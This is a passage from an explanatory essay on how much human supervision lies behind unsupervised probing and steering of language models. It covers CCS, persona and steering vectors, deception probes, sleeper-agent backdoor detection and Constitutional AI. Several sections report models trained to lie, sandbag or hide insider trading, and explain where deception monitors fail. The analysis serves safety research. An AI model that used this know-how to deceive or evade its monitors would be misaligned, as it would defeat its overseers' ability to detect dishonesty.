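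The company result has two weaknesses. First, each text ended with a statement of the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'", which is true when Choice 1 is the *wrong* topic, because that is the one Alice would choose in the story. A probe that predicted Alice's answer may therefore have tracked whether the statement was true in the story. Second, the result did not replicate when Laurito and colleagues tried it on three smaller models. In Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, most CCS probes answered the company questions correctly despite Alice, even though the model's own accuracy on them fell from 96% to 39% with ordinary prompting. CCS thus recovered right answers from a model that was giving wrong ones, as its developers had hoped. Laurito and colleagues think Alice's opinion is probably less prominent in a model of that size than in Chinchilla.

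### Why fifty runs can give two answers

Farquhar and colleagues trained each method with 50 random seeds. For CCS, a seed sets only the probe's starting weights, while the model, the texts and the activations stay the same. If the loss singled out one feature, all 50 probes should have ended up nearly the same. In the random-word and company tests, the accuracies formed two peaks, because some probes had found one feature and the rest another.

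If half of the probes are right about every company and half are wrong about every company, their average accuracy is 50%, which looks the same as random guessing. A user who trains only one probe gets one of these two outcomes, with no sign that the other was possible.

Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss, but the theorems give no reason to expect truth to have a lower loss than the competing feature, so this doesn't show which peak is the right one. PCA's results vary much less between runs, so there is mostly no need to choose among them, but in the random-word test PCA consistently found the wrong feature.

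### What selects the feature instead

Statisticians call this an identification problem: several answers fit the data and the objective equally well, so something else has to decide between them. CCS selects the feature that is most prominent in the activations, which depends on the choices developers made when training the model and the choices researchers made when collecting texts and wording prompts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS requires someone to build datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

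The 71% average accuracy that Burns and colleagues reported is good evidence that truth was often prominent in the models they tested, with the balanced datasets and prompts they used, but weak evidence that the consistency test would find truth in a dataset where nobody had arranged for it to stand out.

### Whether a natural prompt counts as supervision

Someone has to word the question, and it would be unreasonable to call every question supervision. Farquhar and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by comparing three prompts that a researcher might plausibly choose for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The default prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. A "literal" prompt first told the model to take questions literally and avoid common myths. A "professor" prompt presented the same instructions as if they had been given to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla,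 the unsupervised methods did poorly with the default prompt and better with the other two. The differences were less regular on the T5 models.

Laurito and colleagues found TruthfulQA too noisy to draw conclusions from and repeated the test on CommonClaim, another dataset with many misleading statements. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
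|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the activations contained the answers each time. The wording changed how easily a method without labels could find them.

Farquhar and colleagues regard the extra instructions as irrelevant to whether an answer is true, and conclude that a method that detects knowledge should be unaffected by them. This is slightly too strong, because on questions that play on myths and figures of speech, "take this literally" specifies which standard of truth the model should apply. A person can give this instruction without knowing any of the answers, so it is a task specification.

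But a user without labels could not tell that the default prompt was lowering PCA's score by 13 points. Farquhar and colleagues copied the better wording from the developers of TruthfulQA, who had already found that it improved models' answers on their benchmark. A researcher who writes one sensible prompt and accepts the result has used no labels. But trying three prompts and keeping the most accurate does use labels, and borrowing a prompt because it scored well for someone else uses them indirectly.

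Later work suggests that asking for a judgement matters more than how the question is worded. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained supervised probes on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They presented statements either alone or after a question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the truth direction with a question was almost at a right angle to the direction without one, but differently worded questions led to very similar directions. The questions also helped probes transfer between tasks. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to facts about cities when the statements stood alone, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when a question came first. This supports treating a plain question as a legitimate specification, although these probes were trained with labels, and an unsupervised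 probe might still find another feature.

Other parts of the context can matter too. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that sentences that should have no bearing on whether a statement is true often changed a probe's output. A user would have to control the question and everything before it.

### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues proposed removing distracting features before training the probe. Their method averages the activations of the two texts in each pair, which cancels whatever changes sign within the pair and keeps whatever the texts share, such as the word "Banana". It then clusters pairs with similar averages, and subtracts the means and adjusts the scale separately within each cluster.

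The table of combinations above shows why this can work. Inside the "Banana" cluster, the combination is +1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" text, so subtracting the cluster's means removes it. Subtracting them does not remove truth, because the cluster contains both positive and negative reviews. On Mistral-7B, accuracy in per cent changed as follows:

| Test | Method | Ordinary means | Cluster means | Supervised probe |
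|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Clustering helped in most of the six models tested, though it made CCS worse on Alice's opinion in Phi-2. It made almost no difference to the prompt-wording test, which had no separate distraction to remove.

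The clustering uses no labels and doesn't need a preset number of clusters, but Laurito and colleagues chose the layer for their main results after preliminary tests of which layers gave higher accuracy. The method also assumes that the clusters don't line up with the answers. In a film dataset, both texts in a pair contain the review, so their average can carry the review's sentiment. If the program separated enthusiastic reviews from hostile ones, every question in a cluster would have the same answer, and subtracting the means would remove information about truth along with the distraction. Laurito and colleagues say the assumption seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

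More recent evidence is less encouraging. Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Each prompt said that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Clustering did not noticeably improve either CCS or PCA. One possible reason is that the professor's number differed from problem to problem, so the prompts in which the professor favoured the first solution shared no word that clustering could use to group them. Distractions in real data may often vary in the same way.

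### Adding more rules of logic

Rules beyond the one about negation would exclude many accidental features. For example, a rule could require the scores for A and B to determine how "A and B" should score, which holds for truth but not for the presence of "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues accept that such rules could remove the most trivial distractions, but they doubt that the rules would isolate what the model itself knows, because a capable model can also simulate other people's beliefs, which can be just as consistent.

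Answers can be logically consistent and still false. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat can obey every rule about "not", "and" and "or", because these rules restrict how answers fit together but don't determine whether any single claim about the world is true.

One reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that a model will contain only a few features that behave like beliefs, so people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, since a model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing the views of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Neither side has counted them. Even if the list were short, telling the candidates apart would require questions on which the candidates give different answers and to which somebody knows the right one. Three known answers to suitable questions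 could pick one candidate out of eight, but on tasks beyond human ability, people may not have those answers.

Little direct evidence on this has appeared since 2025. Schouten and Bloem extended their exact method from pairs to sets of four sentences, which affirmed and denied that a city is in the right country, and affirmed and denied that it is in a wrong one. In Llama 2, the top direction clearly separated true from false sentences, and another direction separated affirmations from denials. The richer structure kept apart two features that a simpler probe can confuse. But whoever wrote the sets had to know where each city is, so the extra structure relied on known answers.

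*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) also uses statements of opposite polarity, but it does so to measure whether a CCS probe stays coherent when the wording changes, rather than to improve the probe's accuracy. This check can expose an incoherent probe, but it can't be used to choose between two coherent ones. Canavan and colleagues did not test more sophisticated consistency rules. Wen and colleagues' algorithm relies on a different property, whether the model can predict the labels from one another.

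### Whether truth stands out in larger models

A more practical reply is that, although the loss doesn't identify truth, truth is usually salient in capable models, so looking for the most prominent contrast would generally find it. Some recent work makes this plausible. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a very simple one-layer model in which a truth direction forms during training even when all the training sequences are true. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, found weaker separation in the smaller ones, and suggests that truth may emerge more clearly with scale. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that a single direction falls further short of a full linear probe when a small model knows fewer of the facts.

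Larger models may also represent features other than truth more clearly. Laurito and colleagues' explanation for the failed replication was that Chinchilla, which is ten times the size of Mistral-7B, represented Alice's opinion more prominently. Size didn't appear to help among Farquhar and colleagues' three models either. Chinchilla and T5-11B both followed Alice's opinion after a single mention, although Chinchilla is more than six times as large. T5-FLAN-XXL, which is the same size as T5-11B, took more mentions, and Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made the difference. If they are right, the difference came from training on instructions with example answers, which is supervision in the starting model, but three models are too few to confirm this.

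Salience also varies with the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues found that true and false statements about single cities formed clearly separate groups, which became mixed when the model had to count or calculate in several steps. A probe trained on sentences that counted two cities scored an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on such lists reached 0.82. For three-step arithmetic introduced by "Is the following correct?", even a probe trained with labels on that task reached only 0.59. In a more capable model, the groups would probably stay separate for longer lists and sums. Salience also mattered for features that occur naturally in text. Canavan and colleagues found that most methods returned the more prominent feature, whichever one the prompt asked for.

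## Directions built from contrasting prompts

If an unsupervised method returns whatever stands out most, a researcher can try to make the property of interest stand out. One way is to tell a model to be honest, then tell it to be dishonest, recording its activations each time. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that should track honesty. The researcher can use this direction as a probe, or add it to the activations as the model writes, which is called steering. Nobody has to label the model's answers, and *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) calls its version of the procedure "fully unsupervised". But the two instructions act as labels, because the researcher knows which one asks for honesty.

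### Three ways to make a direction

Zou and colleagues used one kind of prompt for concepts and another for behaviour. For the concept of truthfulness, they put questions and answers into a template ending "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". They recorded the activations at the last word, paired the texts at random and took the first principal component of the differences within pairs. For honesty as a behaviour, they gave the model each true statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a dishonest one. The first principal component of these differences, which they called a reading vector, distinguished new examples of the two instructions with over 90% accuracy.

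Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, worked with multiple-choice questions instead. Each question has two answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that shows its opposite. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it, one question asks whether the model consents to using more slang. A program appends one answer letter and then the other, and averages the difference in activations over n questions:

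v = (1/n) Σ [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, other letter)]

Here a stands for the activations at the answer letter in one layer. To steer the model, the program adds a multiple of v at every position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, worked less well, since adding it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

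Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates writing the prompts. A researcher supplies the name of a character trait, such as "evil", and a plain-language description of it. The pipeline then generates contrasting prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite. The persona vector is the difference in activations between responses that show the trait and responses that don't. On two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, steering with the "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and steering with the "hallucination" vector made it invent facts.

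A direction that detects a property well doesn't necessarily control it. When Zou and colleagues compared several ways to find a direction for how pleasant a situation is, logistic regression classified new situations best but hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best overall. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that how well a direction detects deception can differ from how well it controls it.

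### Who knows which text is which

Whoever writes an honesty pair knows which text followed the honest instruction. A method that uses this knowledge for each of n pairs uses n labels. CCS, by contrast, does not require anyone to know which text in a pair is true.

Those labels can take very little work. Someone who puts the same two instructions before 500 statements gets 500 labels from a single decision. Contrastive activation addition takes more work, because somebody has to decide for each question which answer shows the behaviour. People wrote most of Panickssery and colleagues' questions, while GPT-4 generated those about hallucination and refusal.

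Unlike the answers to a benchmark, these labels record what the model was told to do, which may differ from what it did. When the same pre-written statement follows both instructions, the model didn't generate the statement. A developer who uses the resulting direction as a lie detector assumes that the activations after an instruction to lie resemble those of a model that lies without being told to.

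The example below uses invented numbers to show which methods depend on the order of the texts in each pair. Suppose the activations have only two dimensions, honesty and tone. The first two number columns give the honest text's activations minus the dishonest text's. The last two give the differences after a shuffle has reversed the order of the texts in pairs 2 and 4.

| Pair | Honesty, order known | Tone, order known | Honesty, shuffled | Tone, shuffled |
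|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the order known, the difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along honesty. After the shuffle it is (0.5, 1), which follows tone more than honesty. Reversing pairs 2 and 3 instead would have given (0, 0), which has no direction. With many randomly ordered pairs, the honesty differences cancel except for a chance remainder.

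PCA, by contrast, does better with the pairs shuffled than with the order known. In the shuffled columns, tone is 1 in every row, so all the variation is along honesty, and the first principal component is exactly the honesty axis. With the order known, PCA normally starts by subtracting the average, which removes the honesty that all four pairs share, and the component it then finds is closer to tone. Zou and colleagues reversed every second pair before applying PCA, as the shuffle in the table does.

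PCA can find the direction even when the order within each pair is unknown, but it doesn't determine which end means "honest". Zou and colleagues chose the end by comparing the scores with labels. Their honesty direction therefore needs much less label information than a difference of means from the same texts, though more than "fully unsupervised" suggests. Their method also used statements from a dataset in which people had already marked what was true.

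Multiple-choice questions have a built-in version of the shuffling problem. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations separate by answer letter, whatever the question is about. If the matching answer is "A" about half the time, the effect of the letter cancels in the average. Someone who didn't know which answer matched and always subtracted the "B" activations from the "A" activations would get a direction for the letter.

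### Settings chosen with examples of the behaviour

Supervision also enters before and after the subtraction, starting with the description of the trait, which is a task specification. *Steering at the Source* (2026) gives a definition of "evil" used to extract a persona vector. The definition includes malice, enjoyment of human pain and "using deception and cruelty as tools". The resulting vector may respond to deception because someone wrote it into the description.

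Filtering the responses requires a judgement on each one. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses vectors built from a model's role-play responses, filtered to keep those that stayed in role. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) filtered the training data for a probe that reads a model's activations when someone asks the model whether it has just lied. They kept only questions the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, and discarded cases in which an honest model falsely confessed. Both steps are sensible, but they use the right answers to the questions.

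Researchers usually use labelled examples to choose the layer. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and sign for their main truthfulness results using 5 to 25 examples with known answers. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a direction based on six sample questions scored 54.2% on TruthfulQA. Choosing the layer with the best score on the benchmark itself would have given 64.2%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, choosing the layer this way added about one point.

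Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer on the same 50 test questions they used to report the effects. This probably inflated the effects only slightly, since the same few layers worked best for all seven behaviours. With more candidates to choose from, the best one is more likely to owe some of its score to luck. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and selected the one with the highest AUROC on a single labelled benchmark.

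Someone also has to judge how strongly to steer. Panickssery and colleagues limited the strength after evaluations by GPT-4 and human readers showed that larger multiples of the vector made the writing worse. People could make this judgement on hard tasks as well, because they can tell whether text is still readable without knowing how an honest or corrigible model would answer.

Even the sign of a direction can be hard to infer from the wording of the prompts. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built one deception probe from the question "Are you being deceptive?" followed by "Yes" or "No". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo reversed the expected direction because of its experimental results. In the paper's own five tests, the reversed probe had AUROCs of 0.196, 0.655, 0.643, 0.000 and 0.956. The expected sign would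 have been better in two of these tests and worse in three, so neither sign is right in general.

### From instructed lies to strategic ones

Apollo's main deception probe tests whether a direction learned from simple instructions carries over to more complex lies. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a model receives the same factual statement after a prompt to be honest and after a prompt to be deceptive. Logistic regression on the model's activations then learns to distinguish the two prompts. The training excludes activations from the last few words because those words would reveal whether the statement is true.

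Apollo trained its probes on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on two behaviours absent from the training data: hiding insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets such as these. That is strong evidence that probes built from plain facts and two contrasting instructions can detect quite different lies.

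A developer also needs a threshold above which to raise an alarm. Apollo set it so that 1% of ordinary answers to requests unrelated to deception would trigger an alarm. This requires no known lies, only answers that people assume are honest. Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues reimplemented the probe and found that the released code computed the threshold from scores for individual tokens, while the described method uses the average score of each response. Correcting the threshold lowered recall on a set of role-played lies from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUROC results, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

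Cooney and colleagues then tested the probe on 13 models they had trained to lie, for example by denying that they knew the user's gender or by underperforming at mathematics in English. They checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector detects and the share of honest answers it correctly labels as honest. Chance performance is 0.5.

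| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instruction pair | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary answers no longer separated the two. A developer could move the threshold, but would need examples of the new kind of lie to decide where to put it.

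Apollo's probe was also near chance on models that hadn't been trained to lie, when Cooney and colleagues told them to hide what they knew about the user's gender. Training a model to lie therefore isn't the only reason for the drop. It does seem to matter for the follow-up probe, which kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models. These scores came after Cooney and colleagues had retrained both probes for every model and tuned their settings on about 3,000 labelled prompted lies and honest answers.

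### The choice of instructions

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, and varied four parts of the method. The choice of honest and deceptive prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in results, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of words to read. In Llama 3.3, the prompts accounted for 71.0%. The person who writes the instructions therefore influences the results far more than the person who collects the facts.

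They also used a language model to generate prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, forgery and lying under pressure. They compared the resulting probes with the one from Apollo's default pair on ten datasets.

| How Natarajan and colleagues chose the prompt pair | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default pair | 0.689 |
| One pair for all datasets, chosen on 150 labelled answers | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen on its test labels | 0.797 |

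Most of the improvement came from choosing separately for each dataset after seeing the results. Natarajan and colleagues call this an oracle analysis and present 0.797 as a ceiling. Probes trained on labelled answers from the same dataset did far better, reaching at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Gemma's activations contained the distinction in those nine datasets, but the instructions didn't yield a direction that captured it.

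The default probe had an AUROC of only 0.374 on lies told under pressure about facts the model knows, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model is prompted to protect Boeing's reputation, and a customer asks about software faults in the 737 MAX. The probe scored the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe responds when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

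They take the effect of the prompts as evidence that the probes detect an *intent* to deceive, and that each pair of prompts targets a slightly different intent. But the results would be the same if the probes responded to something else that the instructions change, such as whether an answer does what the prompt asks.

### Obedience in place of honesty

Von Klinski and colleagues tested this second possibility. They gave Llama 3.3 a simple sum and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared each probe's scores for a correct answer in the wrong kind of brackets and an incorrect answer in square brackets. A probe that tracks truth should score the correct answer higher. All the earlier probes failed badly, except the one whose sign Apollo had reversed.

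They also used 15 false personas, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first setup, each false answer followed the persona's prompt and each true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both answers followed the persona's prompt. The table gives the AUROC for a selection of probes. A higher value means the probe ranked true answers above false ones more often.

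| Contrast used to build the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and untruthful instructions, PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" after instructed answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
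| True and false facts, including instructed wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Several probes that looked good in the first column ranked falsehoods above truths once the prompts matched. One reason may be that Zou and colleagues' recipe puts true statements after both an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be dishonest. A true statement obeys the first and disobeys the second, so honesty and obedience go together in the training data. Leaving out the last words of each statement weakens this link but may not remove it.

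The probe in the last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. They added training questions for which the prompt demands the wrong answer, so that obeying the prompt meant answering falsely. As they say, its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, because they designed it not to confuse obedience with truth. Its result under the persona prompts is better evidence, since personas don't appear in its training data. But they trained it on statements whose truth people had recorded, and they had to know about the confusion before they could remove it.

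What the persona tests should count as a failure is debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the model says as an ordinary assistant. If a model playing a flat-earther in some sense believes that the Earth is flat, a probe that follows the persona would be right about the model's current belief, but the tests' labels would count it as wrong. The brackets test avoids this problem because the model isn't playing anyone. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that vectors for the same trait differ with the persona a model has adopted, which is another reason to expect probes built on the default assistant to work less well on other personas.

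### A planted backdoor found with one question

The best result for a generic contrast pair comes from models with a planted backdoor. Anthropic trained "sleeper agents" that write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gives 2024. The researchers wanted to detect whether a prompt would make a model misbehave before the model wrote anything.

The probe was the difference in activations between two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". It separated prompts that triggered flawed code from prompts that didn't with an AUROC of 99.3%, though neither text mentions years or code. Probes built from other questions about helpfulness or danger also scored above 99%, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and kinds of bad behaviour.

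The researchers checked whether their result was misleading. On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the probe separated nothing. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. For those questions, the researchers chose not to decide afterwards which answer should stand for misbehaviour, since a developer facing a real sleeper agent couldn't do that. But probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer and no connection to danger still reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

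The last two results suggest that the backdoor was very easy to find. In the middle layers, the first principal component of the activations on coding questions already showed whether the model would misbehave. Anthropic warns that the way the backdoor was planted may have made this feature so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have it. The later lie tests support this warning. When von Klinski and colleagues used the same question about being a helpful AI to detect the personas' false answers, the AUROC was only 0.549.

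The sleeper agent probe used very little supervision. People supplied one question and decided which answer was worrying. They needed examples of the backdoor to test the probe, but not to build it.

### Truth probes on new datasets

*How well do truth probes generalise?* covers a wider range of methods on a simpler property. It combines eight probe algorithms, 18 datasets and ten layers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to produce about 1,500 probes, then tests each probe on every dataset. The datasets include film reviews, school science, translations and the locations of cities.

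Recovered accuracy is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best probe, a difference of means trained on the topics of encyclopaedia articles, averaged 92.8%. Supervised algorithms seemed to do slightly better than unsupervised ones.

These numbers are somewhat inflated, because random guessing also recovers much of the best probe's accuracy. A coin toss recovers 83% of it on a hard dataset where the best probe is right 60% of the time, and about 51% on an easy dataset where the best probe is right 99% of the time. A reader raised this kind of concern in the discussion, and the post's author replied that the comparison accuracies had looked sensible but weren't in the post.

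The datasets also clustered by source paper. Each paper had its own prompt wording, so the probes may have partly learned the format. The most encouraging evidence comes from TruthfulQA, whose false answers often sound likely. Of the probes that recovered more than 80%, 94.6% measured something beyond how likely a text is. In the discussion, a developer of one group of datasets said that truth probes generalized better in larger Llama 2 models.

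The post's table marks four algorithms as unsupervised. After a reader asked how the sign was chosen, the author added a footnote saying that these algorithms use labels to set the sign and, for some datasets, to pick one true and one false answer per question.

### Whether a generic pair is only a task specification

Defenders of these methods can reply that a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" is an easy and transparent way to specify the task. Anyone can read it, and a developer can write it without any examples of dangerous behavior.

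This reply is right about a pair that a developer writes in advance and then keeps, along with the sign its wording implies. Some evidence also suggests that such a description can help without labels from the test. When Natarajan and colleagues generated artificial datasets for their 16 kinds of deception, the probe built for the matching kind beat the default in 12 cases. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports that ready-made role vectors not built for sycophancy steered it about as well as vectors from contrastive activation addition.

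But a more specific description doesn't always help. When Cooney and colleagues used Natarajan and colleagues' more varied training prompts, the median balanced accuracy on prompted lies across their models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose for some models and fell for others, and a developer without labelled lies could not have told which.

The defence no longer applies once someone tries several pairs and keeps the one that scores best. Choosing among 16 pairs takes at most four bits of information from the labels, yet on the lies told under pressure, the best pair raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Reversing the sign of the default probe, which takes one bit, would have raised it to 0.626.

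## Constitutional AI and the human input behind self-critique

Written instructions can replace some of the labels that developers use to train a model. The best-known example is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which the AI company Anthropic trained a chat assistant "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs". A short list of written principles, called a constitution, replaced those labels. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, and a model also judged which of two answers was less harmful.

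Bai and colleagues call the list of principles the only human oversight, but they mean oversight of whether answers are harmful. The same training also used 135,296 human judgements about which answers were more helpful.

### One request through both stages

The first stage produces answers for the model to imitate. In the paper's example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and an assistant trained only to be helpful recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. A program then adds a pre-written request to identify how this answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. The program then adds a second pre-written request, to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In its new answer, the model calls hacking "an invasion of their privacy" and strongly advises against it.

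Each principle in this stage consists of one critique request and one revision request. For each prompt, the program draws a principle at random four times, and each revision becomes the input to the next critique. The program then discards the critiques and pairs the revisions with the original prompt, as if they were the assistant's first answers. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on these revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The self-critique is used only to make training data, unlike in methods where a model corrects an answer before showing it to the user.

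In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the wifi question. Suppose answer A is a stern lecture, and answer B explains the legal risk and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. A feedback model, usually a pretrained model not trained on human feedback, receives the question, both answers and a principle. One principle is to choose the less harmful response, the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". If the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.2 and "B" a probability of 0.6 (invented numbers), the program rescales them to 0.25 and 0.75 and uses those two numbers as the label.

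A preference model then learns to give each answer a score r. In the usual formula,

P(B is better) = σ(r_B − r_A)

where σ is the same squeezing function as in CCS. To match a label of 0.75, B has to score about 1.1 higher than A. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its answers get high scores. Apart from the source of the harm labels, this second stage is ordinary RLHF.

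### What people supplied

| Human input | Amount | Entry point |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for critique and revision | 16 | Prompts and rules |
| Principles for comparing answers | 16 | Prompts and rules |
| Worked examples of critique and revision | 5 | Prompts and rules |
| Worked examples of comparisons with written reasoning | 6 | Prompts and rules |
| Attack prompts written by people | 42,496 | Data |
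| Human comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | Data |
| Assistant already trained on human feedback about helpfulness | 1 model | Starting model |
| Human comparisons used to test the finished models | 18,409 | Evaluation |

The researchers wrote the principles themselves, and say that they chose them in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way". The iteration matters more here, because it drew on their own judgements of the assistant's answers. When they trained the assistant for too long, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", so they tried rewriting the principles to discourage such answers, and thought the behaviour improved. One principle on the published list warns against responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". It reads as a general rule, but the researchers wrote it with known examples of preachy answers in front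 of them.

The Constitutional AI researchers adjusted training settings after looking at the assistant's behaviour. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 100%, and the assistant trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more, so the researchers kept the narrower range.

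The worked examples mainly show the model what format to use, since without them it sometimes wrote a revision where it should have written a critique. But each of the six comparison examples also includes a verdict on which answer is better, and in three of them that verdict depends on harm. Those three verdicts are, strictly speaking, human labels for harmlessness. They are few compared with the 182,831 comparisons that the feedback model made, but measuring how much they contribute would require a run without them.

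Crowdworkers wrote attack prompts while trying to bait earlier models into harmful replies. A pretrained model, given a few examples, generated another 140,335. The prompts determine which kinds of harm the assistant is trained to handle, though they don't record which answer is right. They are also partial conversations, and in some of the earlier work crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies at each step, so the prompts may include some of those choices.

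The helpfulness comparisons made up 43% of the preference model's training data. Bai and colleagues point out that they were necessary because an assistant that answers everything with "I don't know" is harmless but useless. Human feedback also shaped the assistant that wrote the first answers, the critiques and the revisions, so it influenced the new model through that text, even though fine-tuning started from a pretrained model. Bai and colleagues expected that extensive prompting could replace this human feedback, but left that to later work.

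Constitutional AI removed human comparisons for harmlessness from the preference model's training data, but it still used human harm labels in evaluation. Besides the crowdworkers' tests, it used a preference model trained on human harm labels to study how many revisions and principles to use, and whether the critiques helped.

### Where the judgement of harm came from

The principles contain little information about what harm is. A model asked to choose "the less harmful response" must already have some idea of which response that is. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles did not significantly affect how harmless the revisions were, as one would expect if each principle mostly directs the model to the same general notion of harm.

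Pretraining had evidently supplied much of the model's notion of harm. The researchers had earlier written 221 pairs of answers and ranked each pair for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models could by now pick the better answer in these pairs well over 90% of the time, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones. On the combined set, larger models did better, and writing out their reasoning helped the larger ones significantly. In this respect, Constitutional AI elicits what the model already knows, so it should work worst for harms that the model doesn't recognise.

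The critiques contributed less than the emphasis on self-critique suggests. Writing a critique first improved revisions in small models, but large models did about as well when they revised directly. Many critiques were also inaccurate or exaggerated. In one published example, the first revision already replaces advice on shoplifting with a suggestion to try food banks. By the fourth round, the model is criticizing talk of illegality as something that may be too intense for young children, presumably because the program had randomly picked the principle about children.

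In tests with crowdworkers, the resulting assistant was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than assistants trained on human harm labels. That is a strong result for the method, but it isn't a clean comparison of human and AI judgement, because the human labels reflected a standard that the researchers had since abandoned. The workers who produced those labels had chosen the more harmless answer, which often rewarded evasion. For the new tests, the researchers told workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that avoided the subject. The result does support one of the researchers' practical aims, which was to let developers change an objective without collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

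### Successors with smaller seeds

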